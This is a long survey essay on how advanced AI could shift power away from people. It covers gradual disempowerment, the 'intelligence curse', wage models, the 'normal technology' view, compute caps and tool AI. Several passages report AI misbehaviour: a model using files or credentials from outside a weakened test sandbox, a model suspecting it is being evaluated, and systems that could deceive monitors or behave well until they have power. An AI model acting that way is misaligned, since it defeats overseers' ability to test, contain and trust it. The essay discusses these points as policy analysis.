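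David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, teaches computer science at the University of Toronto and used to lead a team at Anthropic. He told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks democracy spread mainly because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies and richer economies. If he is right, AI that produces and fights more cheaply than people would remove the main reason for democracy. If moral conviction also played a large part, democratic rights might survive even when countries no longer need their citizens to work or fight.

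Companies that replace staff with AI undercut those that don't. Managers also hand decisions to AI, because meetings are slow when a rival's AI can decide in seconds. As wages shrink, ordinary customers have less influence over what companies produce. Government officials rely on AI to advise them and to draft and carry out laws, and eventually the police and army need few recruits.

Cultural ideas used to spread only through human minds, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can produce ideas and pass them to one another without relying on people. The belief that people should make way for machines could therefore spread even if it harmed every person who adopted it.

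People who lose influence in one of these areas can usually regain it through another. Workers who lose out in the market can vote for redistribution, and citizens with a bad government can organize, publish and strike. But a strike achieves little once AI does the work. The companies that own the AI have more money for lobbying, and media made by AI may persuade voters that automation is inevitable or that nothing is wrong. If they are persuaded, voters won't demand laws to slow automation, and the economy will depend even less on human workers.

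*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral starts in culture, because people's values guide how they govern everything else. It treats social media as proof that algorithms can already radicalize politics and change election results, but the source it cites dates from 2014, too early to have measured most of those effects. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world use of language models, suggests a more modest path. A person working with AI may produce work that reflects human values less well than what people would make alone. If such teams are also faster and better, they will get the work anyway, and more of the economy and culture will express values that nobody chose.

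### A state that no longer lives off wages

This table illustrates the effect on government using an invented country whose tax rates stay the same.

| Billions of dollars a year | Before automation | After automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wages | 600 | 150 |
| Profits, mostly of companies that own AI | 400 | 2,850 |
| Revenue from a 30% tax on wages | 180 | 45 |
| Revenue from a 20% tax on profits | 80 | 570 |
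| Total revenue | 260 | 615 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 69% | 7% |

Before automation, a tenth of the workforce could cost the government 7 per cent of its revenue in lost wage tax by going on strike. After automation, the same strike costs it 0.7 per cent. If five companies each earn 400 billion of the profits, any one of them can threaten to move abroad, which would take away 13 per cent of government revenue.

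Investing in people also stops paying for itself after automation. Suppose a school programme costs 10 billion a year and raises wages by a tenth. It brings in 18 billion in extra tax before automation, but only 4.5 billion afterwards.

Yet this government could easily afford to look after everyone. Workers' take-home pay has fallen by 315 billion, while revenue has risen by 355 billion. The state could replace all the lost pay, perhaps through a citizen's dividend like the one *AI 2040* proposes, and still have 40 billion left over. But it has much less reason to spend money on citizens. The remaining reasons are their votes, their ability to make trouble and the decency of whoever is in charge.

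### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future AI economy to states that live off oil or minerals rather than their people's work, many of which neglect their citizens. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then to cut employees level by level, until a few firms have no human employees. Governments and companies would then gain little by investing in people. A steep rise in the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes would be a sign that this was happening. That share was 11.5 per cent in the average rich country in 2022. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil, and the invented country gets 93 per cent from taxes on profits.

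But oil states differ greatly. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each was under an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which also compares AI to oil, includes Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to believe given how few young children die there.

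The comparison shows that a state can neglect people it doesn't need, and that some states choose not to. Drago and Laine cite research that attributes Oman's welfare state to its rulers' fear of revolt. They doubt that fear would restrain a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. Norway is a more hopeful case. It has saved over $300,000 per citizen from its oil, but it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Countries that were fairly democratic before they found oil have generally stayed that way. By this reasoning, the quality of a country's institutions just before full automation matters a great deal.

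Drago and Laine still expect AI to be a worse curse than oil. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state needs people to run it.

### What economists expect of wages

All this assumes that wages lose most of their importance. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which AI automates simple tasks first and harder ones later. Automation initially raises wages by making the whole economy more productive, but past a certain point it lowers them because labour is no longer scarce. If there is a limit to how hard tasks can be, AI eventually does all of them and wages collapse, however much people save. If enough very hard tasks always remain, wages can keep rising.

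*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) adds timelines to these results. When full automation takes 20 years, wages grow for a while and collapse before the end. When it takes five years, the collapse begins in year three. Korinek took both periods from a guess that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023 and used them as inputs, so the model doesn't predict when wages will actually collapse. In the model, slowing automation could also help workers considerably, but the lost output would keep growing.

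Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more cheerful about pay. Suppose it takes α units of compute to do what a person does in an hour, and each unit costs c. No employer will pay the person more than α × c, and as compute becomes abundant, wages settle at that level. Restrepo expects them to be higher on average than before AGI. But labour's share of income still falls towards zero. In a simple version with L hours of work and Q units of compute, the share is

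αL / (αL + Q).

If people's work is worth 100 units of compute and the economy also has 100 units of compute, people receive half of all income. If the compute grows to 9,900 units, their share falls to 1 per cent, even though each person earns as much as before.

The amount of compute needed to replace a worker may also keep falling. Genewein and colleagues assume that the cost falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that AI can do for $100,000 a year today would cost about $100 a year in five years. A person whose pay fell to match would be no worse off if everything they buy got cheaper just as quickly. Software probably would get cheaper that fast, but food and housing need land, and the price of land could rise as AI companies compete for it.

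Some jobs might survive because nobody bothers to automate them. Restrepo distinguishes work that growth depends on from work it doesn't, and thinks all compute may go to the first kind. According to Fortune (2026), he believes this could leave most of today's work to people. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion* that his predictions are for a world with both AGI and abundant compute.

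The difference between the two models matters a lot for workers, but much less for the argument about influence. People whose work isn't needed for growth have an income, but they can't disrupt the economy by stopping work. They could be busy, comfortable and richer than people are today, yet have almost no economic bargaining power.

### Whether honest advisers would help

AI itself might warn people in time. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that if researchers solve alignment, anyone in power can ask a truthful superintelligent assistant where events are heading. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the United States, China and the leading AI companies could lose control after hearing the answer. They are few enough to negotiate, and because they deal with one another repeatedly, each can punish a rival who cheats. Davidson thinks that, with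 alignment solved, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as a small group taking all of it or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

Kulveit replied in the comments that an institution's AI will be aligned with the institution, and that chief executives and prime ministers already spend much of their time serving the organizations they supposedly lead. An AI that obeyed a president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist that. But an AI that served "the state" might leave people to approve decisions they no longer make, much as the British government acts in the name of a king who decides very little. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't notice this and change the AI's goals.

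Competition could lead people to lose control even if AIs do what they are told. Suppose two rival teams each have a perfectly obedient AI. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other gives the same instruction but adds that people must stay in charge. The first team may win because its AI has fewer restrictions, but its members end up with no control. A sceptic responded that owners who want power for themselves would never agree to give up all control, and would instead let AI run everything while keeping the right to spend the profits.

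A lot depends on how much keeping people in charge slows growth. Suppose two teams start at the same size, and the one without this constraint grows 10 per cent a year. If the team that keeps people in charge grows 9.5 per cent a year, it is still 91 per cent as large as its rival after 20 years. If it grows 5 per cent a year, it is 39 per cent as large. Nobody has a good estimate of the real slowdown, and the two sides of this debate seem to assume very different ones.

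Davidson also built the most convincing version of the argument he could. In it, about 20 AI companies compete across several blocs. Their systems don't seek power, but they pursue some worthless aims of their own. People who tolerate this gain an advantage over people who don't, and adopt beliefs that justify it. They come to prefer AI systems that play down the long-term harm. The sceptics keep some of their money, but they launch fewer AI companies and their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this more persuasive than he had expected, but he doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for years while millions of superintelligent systems were working on alignment.

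Even if his main objection is right, most people are still in a bad position. He agrees that the process could disempower everyone except those who own capital or control AI, without anyone plotting to seize power. He and Kulveit therefore disagree largely about whether the last few dozen people would lose their power too. An honest adviser could tell everyone else exactly what was happening, but that wouldn't give anyone a reason to need them.

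### Property, votes and protest

Ownership might protect people better than advice would. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all the income they produce belongs to whoever owns them. Even if they did earn wages, people could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent. But only a small fraction of people own much capital, and some of the best investments are closed to the public. In 2025, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic has since prepared to sell shares, but the shares will give buyers almost no control.

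Property also lasts only as long as a state enforces it. Duvenaud told Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but still missed out on most of the wealth it created. Kings likewise went from absolute power to a ceremonial role. One reader objected that kings didn't lose power gently. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to others. That looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss.

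Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep a small income forever. He expects life to be very good at first, with cheap services and luxury apartments. The danger comes later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy is scarce again. A family on an acre of land might then look selfish to a government that could use the same energy to run millions of digital minds. He thinks a faster takeover by misaligned AI will most likely interrupt this process partway through.

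Duvenaud expects politicians in democracies to promise voters that they will stop this, and to fail, because any government that held back automation would fall behind its rivals. He also expects protest to become more disruptive. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had no job, they could block roads all day, and governments that no longer needed them at work would have less reason to let them move freely. Basic income could also divide people, since a larger payment for one group may mean a smaller one for another.

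Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies notice what is happening, argue about it and fight back, yet the paper depicts a slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In his interview, Duvenaud partly answers this by explaining why the resistance he expects might fail. But Jedlička also thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives. People would then be resisting while the economy and the army still needed them, so they would have a much better chance of succeeding.

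Researchers also dispute whether competition forces governments to abandon their citizens. Two talks addressed this question at a July 2025 workshop in Vancouver organized by Duvenaud and others (described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*). According to *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes*, political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued that competitive pressure sometimes makes states treat their own people badly. Liam Patell of the research organization GovAI replied that with only two states, a stable outcome exists in which both maintain welfare. Patell's case may be the relevant one if the United States and China remain far ahead of everyone else.

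### When to act

Davidson would mostly wait. A coup or an AI takeover could be impossible to reverse by the time anyone saw it, but people would have time to study a gradual problem and use better AI against it. Waiting is sensible for research but riskier for laws that depend on ordinary people's bargaining power, because that power declines in the meantime. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* therefore calls for a tax on AI use before governments lose their reason to pass one.

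Drago and Laine would try to keep people needed for longer. They want AI that helps workers do more instead of replacing them, and defences against AI disasters that don't require a central authority. In the long run, they would give each person an AI system aligned with that person and strengthen democratic institutions. These measures would help most while AI still works better with a human partner. Once it works better alone, companies that keep people involved will be at a disadvantage.

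A second workshop was held in San Diego in December 2025. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* lists Korinek on the economics of AI and the researcher Beren Millidge on when competition produces values that people would recognize. One conclusion from the meeting was that a global basic income would be enormously expensive. AI might eventually make it affordable, but by then the people who needed it could have little bargaining power left.

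## The case that ordinary institutions are enough

People who fear a sudden AI takeover or a slow loss of human influence assume that existing institutions won't keep up. Many others expect institutions to cope, as they did with electricity, cars and the internet. The two best-known versions of this view differ about the technology. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks superintelligence is close and that people will get used to it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think superintelligence is a muddled idea and that AI will change society over decades.

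### Altman's gentle singularity

The "singularity" is the point at which technology exceeds human abilities. The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularize the term in 2005, when he forecast human-level AI by about 2029 and a merger of people and computers by about 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Altman argues in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that the takeoff has started and is less weird than one might expect. He expected AI to produce new insights in 2026, which it has, and thought robots might do useful physical work in 2027.

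Altman describes several feedback loops that speed up progress. AI helps researchers build better AI, and the money it earns pays for more data centres. If people build the first million humanoid robots the old way, those robots could then run the mines, lorries and factories that make more robots and chips. Once machines also build the data centres, the price of intelligence should fall towards the price of electricity. Altman puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million queries would cost $34. A team of AI agents working for days uses far more, but the figure shows why he expects intelligence to become very cheap.

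Altman accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear. But he thinks a much richer world could afford policies that are out of reach today, and that people would find new things to do for one another because they care about other people and not much about machines. A subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, and Altman hopes future jobs will look just as fake to us.

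In his plan, developers first solve alignment, by which he means a robust guarantee that AI acts on what people collectively want in the long term. Social media feeds fail this standard because they exploit short-term impulses. The industry then makes superintelligence cheap and widely available, and keeps any person, company or country from controlling too much of it. Society sets broad limits, and people correct their mistakes as they go.

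The order matters, because spreading superintelligence is safe only if the first step has worked. Nobody can yet give the guarantee Altman describes, and competition gives every company a reason to start the second step early. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz objects that Altman is trying to convince readers everything will be fine when the default is clearly the opposite.

Altman also finds it reassuring that progress is "one smooth curve", but a smooth curve can still get steeper. If a technology's power doubles every year, the gain in the tenth year is 512 times the gain in the first, so people's success in adapting to the early years is weak evidence that they will adapt to the later ones. Altman has become more cautious. In July 2026, according to Fortune, he was already thinking about what comes after superintelligence, but in September he backed Amodei's call for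 slower progress, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*.

### Why adoption could take decades

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and finally organizations and laws change to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and that most of the benefits and harms come only after people put AI to use.

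Electricity is their main example of slow adoption. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, it barely showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and reorganize their staff before it raised productivity. Generative AI looked similar in its early years. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used it, but its use accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

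Adoption is slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help detect sepsis early. Real-world experience can also be slow to gather. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed over two decades to go through a similar learning process because they had to practise on real roads.

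In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stress that they would expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities advanced quickly. Neither a disappointing model nor a sudden breakthrough should therefore change anyone's mind about their thesis, so AI's recent successes in mathematics don't refute it, but this also makes it hard to test. They do predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests, and that the world of 2027 will look much like that of 2025. In a footnote, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

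### Control without alignment

Their argument about safety is largely separate. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its dangers may justify extraordinary government action.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the danger comes from power, and that capability alone does not give an AI system power. People can therefore stay in control, they say, by giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs. They recommend that people step in only when something looks wrong, because a person who had to approve every action would soon approve them without checking. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

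Companies have a commercial reason to do this. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was the most careful and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently, because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular algorithm. Regulation has to fill such gaps, as it did when steamboat and meatpacking companies neglected safety to compete.

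Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. This is a good answer to worries about clumsy machines but a weaker one to the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the system behaves well until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can look inside a system and use other AI to catch it lying. But the UK AI Security Institute's finding that agents are becoming harder to monitor suggests that this advantage is shrinking.

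AI companies also don't fit the idea that organizations extend trust slowly. They already let AI do much of their research, where a new model doesn't have to wait for a hospital's approval or a customer's contract. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the speed limits and the claim that control is enough without alignment. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, supports the paper on speed. That speedup is still some way from full recursive self-improvement, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to it.

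### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm, and to avoid "nonproliferation", their term for limiting who can have powerful AI. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff protect people from fraudulent emails whether a person or a model wrote them. If nonproliferation leaves everyone dependent on a few approved models, one leak or shared flaw could affect them all.

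The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) is Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to Thompson. They acknowledge that slow adoption by organizations offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for it. But they doubt that restrictions would help much either. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the methods for building AI are widely known and public models are only months behind the best private ones. They would use that time to test the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids with AI, pay people who report security flaws, and screen orders for synthetic biology. They accept some restrictions, such as testing before release, which could give defenders a head start.

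Two events in the autumn of 2026 support much of this. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33. Moonshot then published the weights, so even a developer trying to limit misuse gave anyone access to far better hacking skills.

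In the same month, researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but it found no reports of mass exploitation. Resilience worked in this case, partly because defenders found the flaws first.

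Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little to build resilience. Resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and accumulated vetoes and procedures have made all three difficult. Their case therefore depends on ordinary institutions working much better than they do now.

### The gap between ability and output

Programming is a good place to look for AI's effects, because AI is very good at it and programmers adopted it early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) tracked 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise.

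Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). At the 180 per cent figure, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before.

Elsewhere the effects are smaller. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53 per cent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before.

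Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who advised on *AI 2040*, thinks forecasters have not taken this gap seriously enough. If someone 10 or 20 years ago had seen the test scores of mid-2026, he argues, they would have expected a transformed world. He suggests several explanations:

- Neural networks may rely more on memory than people do, which would make them look more adaptable than they are.
- Putting AI to use may involve "weak links", steps that it can't speed up.
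- AI systems may struggle to make their work add up. This is Ngo's favourite explanation, and he compares them to psychologists, many of them brilliant, who have made little robust progress in understanding the mind over the past few decades.

The memory explanation has become less plausible since Ngo wrote this in July. In October AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and one expert said the proof introduces a completely new construction (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). No model could have memorized a new construction. Ngo's favourite explanation is harder to judge from such successes, because a computer can check a proof but nobody can check a theory of the mind that way.

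Another forecaster replied to Ngo that the gap depends partly on which test is used. Someone who knew the length of the programming tasks AI could complete would have predicted coding revenue close to the roughly $100 billion that AI companies now earn from it.

The weak-links explanation fits the programming studies best, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose AI does part of a project 100 times as fast as people would, and people do the rest at their usual speed.

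| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of the whole project |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times as fast |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Output rises slowly while people still do a tenth of the work, then rises sharply as AI takes over the last few steps. A small effect today could therefore be followed soon after by a very large one.

AI may be unable to take some of the last steps even if it has the ability. A reader of Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* who works on deploying AI listed legal liability, purchasing rules and knowledge that nobody has written down as obstacles. Either institutions learn to trust AI, or new companies built around AI replace the old ones. The reader doubts that greater intelligence alone would earn that trust, and notes that replacing established companies has taken decades. Such obstacles are plausible for a hospital,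 but much less so for an AI company automating its own research.

### Markets and muddling through

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that customers will pay for alignment because they want products that do what they ask. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that safety has improved along with capability so far, and he questions whether a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone much about making Claude Mythos safe. He thinks people shouldn't give up property rights or hand power to new institutions unless they have a very clear idea of both the risks and the solutions. Amodei agrees with him about 2023 but thinks researchers could learn a lot from a slowdown now.

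Results from recent models support Tabarrok's argument. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 39 per cent of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. But in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Customers can reward only the good behaviour they see, and they can't tell a trustworthy system from one that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

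They also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Suppose a company would earn $10 billion by releasing a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, ten times the profit. But a court could take at most what the company is worth. If that is $1 trillion, the company's expected loss from a lawsuit is only $1 billion, so it would still expect to profit from the release.

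A tax charged in advance could solve this problem. The reader of MacAskill's essay who favoured markets wanted such taxes, along with antitrust rules and redistribution. This plan rests on the standard economic result that markets can reach any efficient outcome if nobody has too much market power, prices include any harm to others, and governments first redistribute wealth in the right way.

But the tax in the example would have to be $100 billion, and the government could set it correctly only if it knew the risk was one in 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for such probabilities. If they are right, it is hard to see how anyone could tax the most serious harm accurately. Redistribution also depends on voters keeping enough power to demand it after the economy stops needing their work.

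Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, distrusts attempts to steer the future by plan and thinks society should muddle through, according to Mowshowitz. Krier notes that some of the measures planners want are already under way, despite predictions that the public would never see the need for them. Forecasters' records also give his distrust some support, because a detailed plan for society has to be right about both the technology and its social effects. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their guide and Kokotajlo has conceded.

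Mowshowitz replies that even people who muddle through need to work out their options in advance. More planning in January and February 2020 would have helped a great deal with COVID, even though almost everyone would have dismissed the proposals as crazy at the time. This is a good argument for preparing several responses, but a weaker one for committing to a single response.

### If superintelligence arrives by 2030

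Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says his view of an AI slowdown depends on how fast AI will advance, which he doesn't know. If AI is a normal technology, he sides with those who see a slowdown as a threat to freedom. If superintelligence is coming by 2030, he thinks expecting things to go well by default is even more naive than expecting governments to cooperate.

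| Claim | If superintelligence arrives by 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| Hospitals, courts and large companies change slowly | Probably still true for a while, but AI companies and attackers don't have to wait for them |
| Better defences against hacking and disease are worth the money | Still true, with less time to build them, but they may not stop a system that outthinks the defenders |
| Restrictions on who has powerful AI won't last | Mostly still true, though a delay of a few months would matter much more |
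| Control is enough without alignment | False if AI can deceive its monitors or talk people into giving it more access |
| Customers will pay for alignment | True for faults they can see, but not for hidden aims |
| Open models and many competing developers make society safer | Possibly the reverse, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge |
| Governments should wait for clear evidence of the danger | False if the first clear evidence is something nobody can undo |
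| People will adapt and share in the wealth | Possible, but only with working alignment and deliberate redistribution |

Buterin suggests that sceptics and worried people agree in advance on events that would make everyone more open to a slowdown, such as an extreme pandemic or unemployment above 25 per cent. Sceptics could accept this because they don't expect such events, and worried people could accept it because they do. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have ignored many supposed red lines before.

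Unemployment may also be the wrong signal. If weak links protect most jobs until late, unemployment could stay low until AI companies already have systems that nobody can control. The speed of AI research would give an earlier warning. METR has begun to measure it, but its estimate for Anthropic is still too imprecise to show which side is right.

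## Proposals for tools and defences instead of superintelligence

Some people who take superintelligence seriously want most of what AI promises without building superintelligence, at least until researchers know how to control it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argues that companies should build only AI that remains a tool. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin argues for speeding up technologies that protect people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go furthest, drafting a treaty that would stop companies from training more capable general models, possibly for decades.

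### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre breaks AGI down into three properties. Autonomy means acting without supervision, generality means coping with a wide range of tasks, and intelligence means doing them well. A self-driving car is highly autonomous, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent within its narrow field. He thinks society can manage systems like these. But a system that matched top human experts on all three properties could replace people entirely, because it would have the combination that makes them effective.

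Tool AI helps people with particular tasks and has no general autonomy. It can be very powerful, and Aguirre doesn't claim it is always safe. He compares it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

He doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence. AI companies hope to use each generation of AI to align the next, which he compares to a fern charming a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but General Motors will do what the fern wants only if the people in charge happen to care about ferns. Testing every generation, as AI companies might propose, may not reveal the problem, because a fern couldn't tell whether a chief executive was lying to it, and people may be in much the same position with AI far cleverer than they are.

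If this is right, winning the race wouldn't help the United States or China, because the winner would be the first to lose control to a superintelligence.

### Caps and liability

Aguirre would limit the compute used to produce any model to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, more than any company had used when he wrote in March 2025. If a model learned from a larger one, the larger model's compute would count too, so developers couldn't use a giant model to get round the limit. He would also limit the speed at which an AI system runs to 10²⁰ operations a second. That is roughly the speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would take about four months to reach the 10²⁷ limit. The United States would act first and then seek an agreement with China and other chip-making countries. Chips that need regular permission to keep working would help enforce the limits.

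The caps are there to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre relies on liability to discourage systems below the caps that combine all three properties. The developer of such a system would have to pay for any harm it did, even if nobody could prove negligence, and everyone involved in making it would share the liability. Grossly negligent executives could face personal liability and, in the worst cases, criminal charges. Ordinary liability rules would apply if the developer could show that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used less than a tenth of the permitted compute.

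He thinks lawsuits alone can't prevent a disaster, so he also proposes licences. Many of the licences require a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

| How many of the three properties are strong | Before training | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
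| Three | An approved safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Any model above either cap | Ban, unless countries agree to lift the cap | Ban, unless countries agree to lift the cap |

These rules would have been much easier to adopt in early 2025, when autonomy lagged well behind the other two properties. Today's agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some systems already on sale arguably belong in the fourth row, so their makers would have to withdraw them or offer a guarantee that nobody yet knows how to give.

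### What tools could still do

Aguirre argues that people would give up little by not building superintelligence. AlphaFold needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4. Aguirre would give better tools to the millions of existing scientists rather than build the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Amodei imagines. Aguirre also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that the models of GPT-4's time could drive 20 or 30 years of incredible growth even if nobody trained anything larger.

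Some of the tools Aguirre describes would help people govern themselves. Residents could "talk to a city" through an AI system that combines the views of millions of their neighbours. Personal AI assistants would be legally required to put their users' interests ahead of those of the company that made them. Other systems would trace where a claim came from, or mediate between groups that don't trust each other. Aguirre doesn't expect the market to supply these tools, so he wants public and nonprofit developers as well.

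Foresight Institute has published two scenarios for 2035 under the name AI Pathways, with input from Aguirre and Buterin. In one, people have powerful AI that speeds up progress but stays under human oversight and democratic control. In the other, development is decentralized and focuses on defence. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents the scenarios as starting points for criticism, not predictions. They come with forecasting questions about key milestones. Future of Life Institute's *How we keep humans in control of AI with Beatrice Erkers* (2025), an interview with the head of the programme behind the scenarios, covers how people might combine the two and how much speed they would give up.

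Aguirre accepts that cures would come later and calls this a real drawback. But he says that people can always build AGI once it is safe, and that almost everyone would still be able to enjoy the benefits. About 62 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay would exclude some 600 million, though better medical tools would save some of them.

He also expects AI tools to displace many workers over several years, and suggests a basic income, as well as payments to the people whose data trained the systems. In Korinek's models, automation raises wages only up to a point, which gives him an argument for stopping partway. But a limit on compute wouldn't necessarily stop automation at the point where wages are highest.

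### Whether tools would stay tools

Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. A short program can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by carrying out each answer and asking the model what to do next. He therefore counts a system as passive only if it would stay passive after modest changes. Few of the leading general models would meet this test.

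Competition also pushes companies to stop checking an AI system's work. Suppose the system writes a piece of software in five minutes and a person takes 25 minutes to check it. A company that skips the check can work six times as fast. If a better system writes the software in one minute, skipping the check makes the company 26 times as fast. As AI tools improve, companies that keep a person involved fall further behind those that don't, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence gradually in this way. Strict liability would make skipping the check more expensive, but only for companies within reach of the courts.

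Buterin also dislikes the trend. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he responded to a developer's post about an autonomous agent by warning against "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI. He thought this led to "slop" instead of solutions to people's problems. Customers have kept buying agents anyway. AI systems will probably remain tools only where the law requires it, and the law would have to cover every country with a serious AI industry.

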